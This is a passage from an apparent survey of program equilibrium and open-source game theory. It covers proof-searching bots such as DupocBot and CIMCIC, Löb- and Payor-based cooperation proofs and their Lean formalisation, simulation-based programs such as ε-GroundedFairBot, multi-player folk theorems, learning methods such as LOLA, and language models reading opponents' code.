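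The results also hold with some randomness. In a variant by Critch and colleagues, the program searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

### Programs that search for an implication

DupocBot needs a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also consider a program with a weaker requirement, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), which looks for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".

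For large k, two of these programs cooperate with each other and with DupocBot, even though it might seem that each would wait for the other to cooperate first. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The opponent therefore cooperates whenever CIMCIC does.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* counts CIMCIC and CliqueBot as similarity-based programs, but not the programs of Barasz and colleagues or of Critch. CIMCIC's play against an exact copy shows why, since "I cooperate" and "my opponent cooperates" are then the same statement about the same code. The first trivially implies the second, so Löb's theorem isn't needed. This is close to Rapoport's argument that two players in the same position will decide alike. But CIMCIC also works with programs that aren't copies, as long as the link between the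 two decisions is provable within the limit.

Conditions stated as implications can also be misread. Critch and colleagues defined DIMCID, a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They meant it to pre-empt exploitation and claimed, as an easy example, that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large enough k it defects against every program, including CooperateBot. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves that if it cooperates, the opponent defects. Finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. Its defection is therefore self-fulfilling, and by the bounded theorem it happens whatever the opponent does.

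CIMCIC avoids this problem because it responds to a proof by cooperating. A proof that it defects would also prove the implication it searches for, so it would cooperate, contradicting the proof. A sound system therefore has no such proof within the limit. The two programs look like small variations on one idea, yet their designers were wrong about one of them, so informal reasoning is a poor guide to what such programs will do.

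### Checking the results by computer

Critch and colleagues allow any proof system that extends PA and meets some conditions on the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues use a specific system, which consists of PA, two extra symbols for the actions cooperate and defect, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They define the length of a proof as the number of symbols in it.

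Leaving open which action is 0 settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Critch and colleagues could not resolve. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. But Critch and colleagues pointed out that the symmetry is imperfect, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof system that both programs use.

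In the new system the symmetry is exact. The argument of Duclaux and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Take any valid proof and exchange the two action symbols throughout. The axioms of PA don't mention the symbols, and the action axiom treats them alike, so the result is another valid proof of the same length.
2. Exchanging the actions in DupocBot's code, including in the statement it searches for, gives CupodBot. A search by one program therefore succeeds exactly when the mirror-image search by the other does.
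3. It follows that exchanging the actions in both programs of a match exchanges the actions they take. In the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, this exchange only swaps the two players, so they must take opposite actions.
4. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't be the one that cooperates.

DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates for every shared k, and with G = 3 their principals get 4 and 0 respectively. Each program takes its default action because its search for a proof fails. DupocBot would cooperate if it could prove that CupodBot cooperates, but no proof of this exists within the limit, even though it is true.

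Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the whole theory in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and main statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. Because Lean checks all the proofs, it doesn't matter who or what wrote them. To be sure that the theorems mean what they appear to mean, a reader needs to inspect only ten basic definitions.

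The largest part of the work, about 96,000 lines, concerns a step that takes one sentence in the informal proof of Löb's theorem, namely that if a statement is provable, PA can prove that it is provable. When proofs have a length limit, the argument also needs a bound on the length of this second proof. Critch and colleagues assumed that its length grows in proportion to that of the original. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. The argument applies the step only to proofs so much shorter than k that even the sixteenth power of their length is below k when k is large.

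### When the outcome depends on a failed search

Twelve programs can be paired in 78 ways, including each program with itself. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of these pairings for large k. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic, which arises when one program has to prove that another program's search will fail.

The simplest case involves CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. It decides by searching for a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot, that statement is false, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot should be able to prove this and cooperate too. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only if its search fails, so DupocBot needs a proof, at most k symbols long, that no proof of at most k symbols exists for the false statement.

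Such a proof isn't always available. A program could search for a proof, up to length k, that it defects, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. In a sound system, the search therefore fails and the program defects, but no proof within the limit shows that it defects. A general method for proving that a search fails, within that search's own length limit, would have produced such a proof, so no such method exists.

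Whether DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot is again a question about consistency. For any particular n, the system can prove the statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction", because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Logicians have shown that the shortest proof of this statement has length at least n raised to some small positive power, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot's search succeeds, both programs cooperate and get 3, and a proof of about n symbols must exist. So if there is no proof that short, the search fails, and DupocBot defects and gets 4.

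PrudentBot has the same problem. In the version without length limits, its DefectBot check works because PA+1 can prove that a search in PA fails. With length limits, Duclaux and colleagues explain, there is no stronger system to use, only a larger limit. They construct a PrudentBot that applies the same limit k to both checks, which answers Critch and colleagues' question of whether a bounded version exists. It defects against CooperateBot as intended, but whether it cooperates with its own copy or with DupocBot depends on the unsolved problem. DupocBot, which uses only the self-fulfilling kind of proof, does cooperate with itself for large k.

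### The cost of searching

The sample code of Critch and colleagues goes through every string of Python's 100 printable characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is the right proof. A computer that checked a billion strings per second would need about 3,000 years to get through the 100¹⁰ strings of ten characters, and ten characters are too few even to prove that DefectBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues call the search "computationally impractical" and establish what the programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

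Searching for proofs in alphabetical order is needlessly inefficient, though. The bounded theorem guarantees that a proof exists, whatever order a program searches in. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they find it and cooperate within a fraction of a second. But the proof has to fit the opponent's actual code, so the more freedom principals have in how they write their programs, the more searching the programs still have to do.

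Finding a proof quickly also helps only when DupocBot cooperates. Before it defects, it has to rule out every proof of length up to k that the opponent cooperates. It could safely stop early if it found a proof that the opponent defects, since a sound system can't prove both that the opponent cooperates and that it defects. If it can prove neither, it has to finish the search.

Shorter proofs would help as well. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor and estimates that this makes the proofs about three times more efficient. Let x be the statement that every program in a group cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls a group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that it cooperates if its cooperation is provable. Suppose each program cooperates on finding a proof that the group is trustworthy, so that □(□x → x) → x. *Self-Referential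 Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* sets out the proof that they all cooperate in six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true of any statement x.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof needs neither a self-referring sentence like Ψ nor the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable. The bounded form of that principle took up most of the Lean formalisation. The gain comes from changing the program's condition, so it doesn't shorten DupocBot's own search. Unless the search is also well directed, a threefold saving makes little difference, because the computation required grows exponentially.

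Nobody has calculated how large k must be. The theorems show that a threshold exists but don't give its value, and if two principals set k too low, their DupocBots would defect against each other. Critch and colleagues list calculating these lengths as an open problem.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept, and that seems right for DupocBot too. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a well-directed search could find their proof and cooperate on an ordinary home computer. They also ask how much the two programs' code could differ before this stopped working.

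## Programs that simulate their opponent

A program that receives its opponent's code can also find out what the opponent does by running that code, without proving anything. This works even when the opponent is a large neural network, for which Cooper and colleagues expect proofs to be difficult or impossible. The obvious program of this kind simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

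```
def CopyBot(opponent_source):
    return opponent(CopyBot)
```

CopyBot does well if its principal goes first. As Oesterheld explains in the interview with Filan, a second principal who knows that the first has submitted CopyBot does best by cooperating, which earns 3 instead of 1. But when both principals submit CopyBot, neither program halts, because program 1 starts by running program 2, which starts by running program 1, and so on. Löb's theorem resolves a similar circularity for two FairBots, but it doesn't apply to two CopyBots, because each must finish simulating the other before it can act.

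### Cooperating at random to end the loop

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld fixes this with ε-GroundedFairBot, a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without running its opponent. The principal chooses ε.

```
def EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent_source):
    with probability ε:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(EpsilonGroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose both principals submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each time the program runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates immediately if the number is below 0.1. Program 1's run might go like this:

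1. Program 1 draws 0.62, so it simulates program 2.
2. The simulated program 2 draws 0.35, so it simulates program 1.
3. The simulated program 1 draws 0.04 and cooperates.
4. The simulated program 2 copies this and cooperates, and so does the real program 1.

Program 2's real move comes from a separate run with its own random numbers. That run might cooperate on the first draw or go through twenty simulations, but it ends in cooperation either way, because the chain can end only when some program cooperates at random, and every program before it copies that action. Two copies of ε-GroundedFairBot therefore always cooperate.

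The chain also ends with probability 1, because the chance that it is still going after n draws is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. It has exactly n runs, counting the original, with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε, so its average length is 1/ε, or ten runs when ε = 0.1. The two principals can choose different values of ε, and one of them can even choose zero, because the other's program will still end the chain. If both choose zero, both programs are CopyBots and the chain never ends.

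The chain has no maximum length. With ε = 0.1, about one chain in 200 has more than 50 runs. Long chains can cause trouble with an opponent that has a time limit. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent but defects if the simulation takes more than a second, and simulating ε-GroundedFairBot could take that long. Filan also finds it wasteful for two programs to simulate each other so many times before doing what they were always going to do. Oesterheld suggests that a compiler could recognise two such programs and work out, without running the chain, that they cooperate.

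### What a defector gains

Suppose principal 1 switches to a program that cooperates with ε-GroundedFairBot with probability 1 − x. That program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it cooperates with the same probability in both. Principal 2's ε-GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability

ε + (1 − ε)(1 − x) = 1 − (1 − ε)x.

Its cooperation has fallen by (1 − ε)x. By the x/G condition, the switch benefits principal 1 only if this fall is less than x/G. Two ε-GroundedFairBots are therefore in equilibrium when 1 − ε is at least 1/G, or equivalently when

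ε ≤ 1 − 1/G.

The limit is a loose 2/3 for G = 3 but only about 0.09 for G = 1.1. Because the response is proportional to the deviation, the same limit is enough to deter both small deviations and complete defection.

A program that always defects still gets something out of ε-GroundedFairBot, which cooperates with it with probability ε. The defector's principal expects 1 + Gε and the other principal expects 1 − ε. FairBot, by contrast, never cooperates with a defector. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain longer when two copies meet, as these figures for G = 3 show:

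| ε | Average runs when two copies meet | DefectBot's principal gets | ε-GroundedFairBot's principal gets against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1/3 |

It matters that ε-GroundedFairBot runs the opponent against ε-GroundedFairBot itself. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program meant to avoid the long chain by running the opponent against CooperateBot instead and cooperating if the opponent does. But the opponent can read the code it is playing against, so its principal can write it to cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against this program.

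Like FairBot, ε-GroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 3 when defecting would earn 4. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld isn't sure this is a fault when a strategic opponent may have written the program. The opposing principal could choose at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. Defecting against CooperateBot would gain 1 if the principal chose CooperateBot, but lose at least 2 if the principal chose the next program on the list. This reason to cooperate doesn't apply to an inanimate object that merely behaves like CooperateBot.

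### A repeated game inside one round

ε-GroundedFairBot resembles *tit for tat*, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. If we read the chain of simulations backwards, the random cooperation at the end is the first round, and each program before it copies the move from the previous round. The real action is the last round.

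Oesterheld generalizes this to ε-GroundedπBot, where π is a rule for responding to the opponent's last move. With probability ε the program makes an opening move, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and applies π to the result. The construction also works for other two-player games, and the program inherits properties of π. For example, tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector by cooperating in the first round, and ε-GroundedFairBot similarly loses a little by cooperating with probability ε.

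The recipe covers only strategies that depend on the opponent's last move alone. Grim trigger, which defects forever once the opponent has defected, depends on the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch depends on the player's own last move as well as the opponent's. A program could get this information by running more simulations, but then the simulations might never end.

### Three or more players

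With three players, the natural extension is to simulate both opponents. Each run then starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new simulations. When ε = 0.1, this gives an average of 1.8 simulations at the first level, 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth. Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, the program halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, it therefore fails to halt with probability at least 8/9.

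In some games, each program needs to simulate only one opponent, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1, while a defector keeps 2 instead. If each program copies the opponent it simulates, cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The programs don't need to identify the first defector, because defecting punishes everyone.

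In another of the paper's examples, player 1's program does need to know who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives every player 3, or defect, which gives the defector alone 8. Defecting therefore gains a player 5, and the other player can take back only 3 of this by defecting in response. Player 1 has to supply the rest of the punishment by taking 3 from the original defector. This money goes to the other of the two, so fining the wrong player would reward the defector. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and finds a defection, it cannot tell whom to fine, because player 2 may have defected only in response to player 3's defection in a further simulation. Cooper and colleagues show that no way of choosing one opponent to simulate solves this problem.

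### Making every simulation stop together

Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers and have them use it to decide when to stop. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.05. Each program then does the following:

1. It counts the numbers before the first one below ε. There are two, so it acts as if two rounds have already taken place.
2. To find out what happened in round one, it runs every program, including itself, on the sequence starting from 0.05. That number is below ε, so all of them make their opening moves immediately.
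3. To find out what happened in round two, it runs every program on the sequence starting from 0.4. These programs work out round one in the same way and respond to it.
4. It chooses its real action in response to both rounds.

Every simulation receives a shorter sequence than the program that started it, and all of them stop at the same number, so the tree of simulations can't grow forever. The programs can also base their actions on every earlier round, which makes strategies like grim trigger possible. The number of simulations still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but most are repeats. A three-player game has only three different simulations per round. If the programs store and reuse each result, and their strategies are quick to compute, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

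Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. Any outcome that gives every player strictly more than their minimax payoff is the result of some equilibrium, including outcomes that require a shared lottery. One such outcome, which Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover, is the even split of 5 each in the fight-or-relinquish game of Kalai and colleagues.

However, the principals have to coordinate on more than they do with ε-GroundedFairBot. Their programs have to use the same random sequence. The programs still halt if their values of ε differ, but they match a repeated game exactly only if the values are the same. The programs may also have private random numbers, and the equilibria rely on punishing any program that uses its private numbers when it shouldn't.

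The principals could create the shared sequence by each including a random seed in their program and having the programs combine the seeds. As in the shared lottery of Kalai and colleagues, no principal could then bias the result. But a finite seed allows only a finite number of rounds. A program that detected that it was in the last possible round could rule out being in a simulation and defect safely. Cooper and colleagues hope that detecting this would take too much computation to be worthwhile, but leave the question for future work.

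### Without shared random numbers

If the programs don't share a random sequence, each can use its own random numbers and pass them to the programs it simulates. The simulations still halt, but two programs may simulate quite different histories. This matters when it takes two players to punish a third.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects while the other two cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. Pirates can also hire lawyers. If two do, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

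With shared random numbers, the other two programs find the same defection in their simulations and both hire lawyers, so the defector gets 9. Now suppose the random numbers are private and pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other programs detects this with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Both hire lawyers with probability at most 9/16. When they don't, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting and 10 by cooperating, an average of 13. Pirate 1 therefore expects at least

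9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75,

which is better than the 10 from cooperating. The other pirates could try to punish by defecting instead, but this would still leave pirate 1 with about 10.66.

Simulating many rounds gives no more information than simulating one. Pirate 1's program can base its decision on a random number that comes after the one that stops the simulations. Simulating earlier rounds removes numbers only from the front of the sequence, so the number it uses is the same in every round. The program therefore defects in all the simulated rounds or in none.

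The problem disappears when payoffs are additive, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The probability of each punishment then matters, but not whether two happen at the same time. In the game where player 1 can fine the others, a defector gains 5 and expects to lose 6(1 − ε), so cooperation is an equilibrium for ε below 1/6. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games with additive payoffs. It applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, where simulating programs can reach every outcome that gives both players more than 1, including unequal ones such as 1.5 for one and 3.5 for the other.

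Other games can be harder even with two players. In one example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles, and player 2 can either return $4 and keep $2 or keep all $6. Suppose player 2's program keeps all $6 with a small probability q. Player 1's program detects this and withholds the money with probability only about q. Player 2 then loses $2 about as often as it gains an extra $4, so it earns more on average by sometimes keeping everything.

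A different pair of simulation-based programs solves this. Player 2's program always returns $4 without simulating anyone. Player 1's program simulates it twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both simulations return $4. If player 2 switches to a program that is greedy with probability q, player 1 sends the money with probability (1 − q)², and player 2 expects

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

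which is never more than the 2 from being fair. The second simulation is safe because player 2's program doesn't start any simulations of its own.

Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based equilibrium has all three pirates cooperating, although Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can achieve this. Cooper and colleagues consider every program that uses the others' code only by running it. They also restrict which programs it can use as inputs to these runs, since it could otherwise learn about an opponent's text by running it against a program that compares texts. Suppose pirate 1 defects only when the random numbers lead to at least t levels of simulation, and that this happens at least 3/4 of the time. To deter this, pirate 2's program has to reach level t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time. But then pirate 2 could defect at that level, and to deter that, pirate 1's program has to reach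 level t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time. The required level keeps rising without end, which is impossible for programs that halt.

| Programs | Shared random numbers | Outcomes they can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy | No | Every individually rational outcome that independent choices can produce |
| Simulation-based | Yes | Every outcome strictly above the minimax payoffs, including shared lotteries |
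| Simulation-based, additive payoffs | No | Every outcome strictly above the minimax payoffs that independent choices can produce |
| Simulation-based, other games | No | Only some of these |

Nobody has worked out exactly which outcomes belong in the last row.

### When principals choose different methods

In the 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld shows that ε-GroundedFairBot and a program that searches for proofs usually cooperate with each other. One such program is DupocBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Let D be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with ε-GroundedFairBot, and E the statement that ε-GroundedFairBot cooperates with DupocBot.

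1. □E → D, because DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof of E.
2. D → E, because ε-GroundedFairBot either cooperates at random or copies DupocBot.
3. □E → E, from lines 1 and 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, E is provable. DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, and so does ε-GroundedFairBot.

CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. When the opponent is ε-GroundedFairBot, this implication follows directly from the opponent's code, so the proof doesn't require Löb's theorem.

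PrudentBot is a harder case because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, whereas ε-GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 cooperates, but one with θ = 0.95 defects. PrudentBot's principal then gets 1.3 and ε-GroundedFairBot's gets 0.9, the same payoffs as when DefectBot meets ε-GroundedFairBot.

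If θ is at most 1 − ε and ε is at most 2/3, any two of these four programs cooperate with each other, and each is a best reply to the other. This largely solves CliqueBot's coordination problem, because two principals who each pick any one of the four get 3, however they write the code. CliqueBot is still incompatible with all four.

The proofs in the note omit the limits on proof length that leave PrudentBot's behaviour partly unsettled. Simulation also doesn't avoid the computation needed to search for proofs, because ε-GroundedFairBot has to run DupocBot, including its entire proof search, unless it cooperates at random.

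## Learned and machine-written programs under full transparency

People designed CliqueBot, FairBot and ε-GroundedFairBot, and each depends on a trick that its designers had to know. Agents built with machine learning would more plausibly get their policies from training or by writing code themselves. Even though cooperative equilibria exist, neither process is guaranteed to find one.

### The input-size problem

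If the principals submit neural networks, the "source code" of each is its list of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that each network must then take the other's weights as input, so at least one network has an input at least as large as itself. Most successful networks, by contrast, are orders of magnitude larger than their inputs.

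Two networks of the simplest kind can't read all of each other's weights. Suppose each network connects every input to h units in its first layer. A network that reads n weights then needs at least h × n weights of its own, so each network must be at least h times as large as the other, which is impossible if h is 2 or more. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop in which each network has to grow to parse the other. A network that reads its input piece by piece and reuses the same weights, as language models do with text, avoids this contradiction, but it still has to make sense of an input as large as itself.

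Lin and colleagues add that weights are a poor description of what a network does. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the behaviour. A single layer of 100 hidden units can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent ways, and a reader would have to learn to treat them all alike. Lin and colleagues see no viable way of doing this at present. CliqueBot would also be much more brittle here, since two separately trained networks would practically never have identical weights.

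### Learning when to simulate

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, avoids the size problem by fixing the form of the program and leaving only four probabilities to learn:

- s, the probability of simulating the opponent
- the probability of cooperating without a simulation
- a, the probability of cooperating if the simulated opponent cooperates
- b, the probability of cooperating if the simulated opponent defects

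ε-GroundedFairBot is the case where these are 1 − ε, 1, 1 and 0. Hutter caps s at 0.999 so that the simulations end, and calculates the outcome with a formula instead of running them.

Two agents start with all four probabilities near 1/2. After each one-shot game, each agent shifts its probabilities slightly in the direction that most increases its own expected payoff, a method called *gradient ascent*. The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 3, with every payoff multiplied by ten. (The results below are divided by ten.)

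The simplest learner treats its opponent as fixed at every step, so it moves towards a best response to the opponent's current program. Two such learners always end up defecting, even though ε-GroundedFairBot is among the programs they could have learned. The x/G condition explains why. When agent 1 cooperates more, agent 2's cooperation rises by r₂ times as much, where r₂ = s × (a − b) for agent 2's probabilities. Agent 1's payoff is therefore

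U₁ = constant + (3r₂ − 1) × c₁,

where c₁ is agent 1's own probability of cooperating. Cooperating more pays only if r₂ is above 1/3. At the start, r₂ is about ½ × (½ − ½) = 0, so both agents learn to defect.

The formula also shows that neither agent has a reason to become more responsive. If agent 2 is fixed, agent 1's program affects agent 1's payoff only through c₁, so a program that reacts to agent 2 does no better than one that cooperates equally often without reacting.

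Hutter also started the simple learners close to ε-GroundedFairBot, with the first three probabilities at 95% and the last at 5%. Here r₂ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting. But cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps. The higher payoff led the agents to drift towards cooperating unconditionally and to simulate each other less. This made them less responsive, which removed the incentive to cooperate.

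### Opponent shaping

An agent can still benefit from becoming responsive if this changes what its opponent learns. In *opponent shaping*, an agent accounts for this effect as it learns, adjusting its own policy partly to steer the opponent's next update.

Hutter illustrates opponent shaping with a bargaining game. A proposer has $10 and offers either an even split or a split that keeps $8 and gives the responder $2. The responder can reject the uneven offer, which leaves both with nothing. A responder that treats the proposer as fixed learns to accept, because $2 is better than nothing. But if the responder accepts uneven offers with probability p, the proposer earns an average of 8p dollars from making them, compared with $5 from an even split. The proposer therefore learns to offer even splits if p is below 5/8. A responder that uses opponent shaping takes this into account and can learn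 to accept uneven offers less often.

The best-known method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' adjustable numbers, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A simple learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). In Hutter's version of LOLA, it changes θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

The term ∇₂V₂ is the direction in which agent 2 would change its numbers to raise its own payoff, and η is the step size agent 1 expects agent 2 to use. Agent 1 evaluates its program against the opponent it expects to face after agent 2's next update. Because θ₁ also affects the predicted update, agent 1 takes into account how its own program changes what agent 2 learns. SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping) multiplies this shaping effect by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen at each step so that shaping can't outweigh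 the rest of the update.

Hutter kept the agents' actual step size at 1 and tried values of η from 0.1 to 100, with 100 runs of 1,000 steps for each. When η was far below 1, LOLA behaved like the simple learner and the agents defected. Around η = 3, mutual cooperation was almost certain, and it remained the most likely outcome at higher values. SOS gave similar results.

The learned programs resemble ε-GroundedFairBot but aren't identical to it or to each other. With η = 1, the two agents in a pair ended with average payoffs of 2.92 and 2.87. Both almost always cooperated after simulating cooperation. The agent with the higher payoff often defected on the rare occasions when it didn't simulate, while the other often cooperated without simulating and sometimes cooperated even after simulating a defection. Payoffs kept fluctuating, which Hutter takes as a sign that the agents were still trying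 to take advantage of each other.

In this game, a principal can't win by submitting a learner with a larger η. A LOLA learner with η = 3 got 2.94 against one with η = 1, which got 2.96. Two learners with η = 3 got 2.98 each, while two with η = 30 got only 2.39 each. Among the learners Hutter tested, η = 3 was close to the best choice against every opponent, so principals choosing among them would end up with cooperation.

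Results were much worse in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that both get −3 if neither swerves. Each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, so the learners push each other towards swerving. A learner with η = 3 got 3.3 against a learner with η = 1, which got 0.98. When both principals chose η = 3, each got about 2.1, barely more than the average of 2 for simple learners. With a common approximation to LOLA or SOS and a large η, both learners went straight because each predicted that the other would swerve.

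Hutter's agents learn cooperative programs, but the programs are restricted to a form that already includes simulation and a way to end it, so neither agent has to work out how to read the other's program. The learning rule also requires each agent to know the other's payoffs and predict how the other will update.

### When each player's number affects both

The model of Todorov and colleagues, in which each player picks a number, has responsiveness built in. With θ₁ and θ₂ for the two numbers, the probabilities of cooperating are

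p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and p₂ = σ(θ₂ + γθ₁),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ sets how strongly each player reacts to the other's number.

The threshold of 1/G follows in a few steps. If player 1 raises θ₁ slightly, p₁ rises at the rate p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂ at the rate γp₂(1 − p₂). Player 1's payoff is G·p₂ + 1 − p₁, so it changes at the rate

Gγ·p₂(1 − p₂) − p₁(1 − p₁).

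When both numbers are zero, both probabilities are 1/2 and the rate is (Gγ − 1)/4, which is positive exactly when γ is above 1/G. Above that threshold, a selfish learner raises its number, which makes both players more cooperative. The threshold is the same wherever the two players are equally likely to cooperate, because the payoffs are additive. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Todorov and colleagues use, the threshold instead rises from 1/4 near full defection to 3/7 at the midpoint and 2/3 near full cooperation.

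Todorov and colleagues tested the prediction in four games, with 100 values of γ and 20 random starts for each. The learned behavior switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted thresholds.

Learning can still end at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose the numbers must lie between −5 and 5, and both players have reached 5. With G = 3 and γ = 0.7, well above the threshold of 1/3, both cooperate almost always and get about 3. If player 1 switches to −4, its own probability of cooperating drops to 0.38, but player 2's drops only to 0.90, so player 1 gets 3 × 0.90 + 0.62 = 3.32. Player 2 reacts too little because σ is nearly flat at high values, much like a program that ignores small defections. Todorov and colleagues also found a profitable deviation at γ = 0.7 with their own payoffs, where the best deviation gained about 1. At γ = 1.5, they found no profitable deviation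 from the cooperative end point.

A principal in the program meta game could submit a program that doesn't react at all, so fixing γ assumes away much of the problem. Todorov and colleagues therefore also let the players learn how to react, by replacing θ₁ + γθ₂ with αθ₁ + βθ₂ plus the output of a small neural network. The network receives only squares and products of θ₁ and θ₂, so it doesn't affect the direction of learning at the midpoint, where the ratio β/α takes the place of γ.

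When the players started with α = 1 and β = 1.5, which is above the threshold, they reached high payoffs. When both coefficients started at zero, the players did not reliably learn to cooperate, although the model can represent cooperation. This is probably for the same reason as with Hutter's simple learners. A player's own coefficients affect only how often that player cooperates, so a selfish learner facing a fixed opponent gains nothing by becoming responsive. The settings may also have helped the players that started above the threshold, since players adjusted their coefficients twenty times more slowly than their numbers. This gave cooperation time to develop before the coupling could weaken.

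### Programs short enough to read

Lin and colleagues propose replacing neural networks with ordinary source code that language models write and read. This removes most of the size problem. A language model with billions of weights can easily read a hundred-line program, and it has already learned to interpret such programs from training on large amounts of code.

In this method, two agents take turns writing programs. On each turn, a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the other agent's current program, writes a program in response, and revises it using error messages and the payoffs from test games. At the end, the procedure returns the pair of programs that had the highest total payoff.

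In three small coordination games, where both players always receive the same payoff, the agents quickly found the best outcome. In a harder game, where two agents must move around a grid and collect food together, their performance was unstable and declined in the later stages.

We can learn little about the Prisoner's Dilemma from these results, because the finished programs don't take the opponent's code as input. Only the language model sees that code, while it is writing the program. Defecting is the best reply to an opponent's program that can't react to changes in one's own. Choosing the pair of programs with the highest total payoff could still select mutual cooperation, but that pair wouldn't be an equilibrium.

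Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let the programs themselves read the opponent's code. They first tested how well language models understand such programs, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. The programs average 76 lines, and the longest has 278. For each one, a model had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In the hardest version, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and replaced the names of variables and functions with random strings. The results include:

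| Model | Original code, direct answer | Original code, after written reasoning | Obfuscated code, direct answer | Obfuscated code, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 41.5% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
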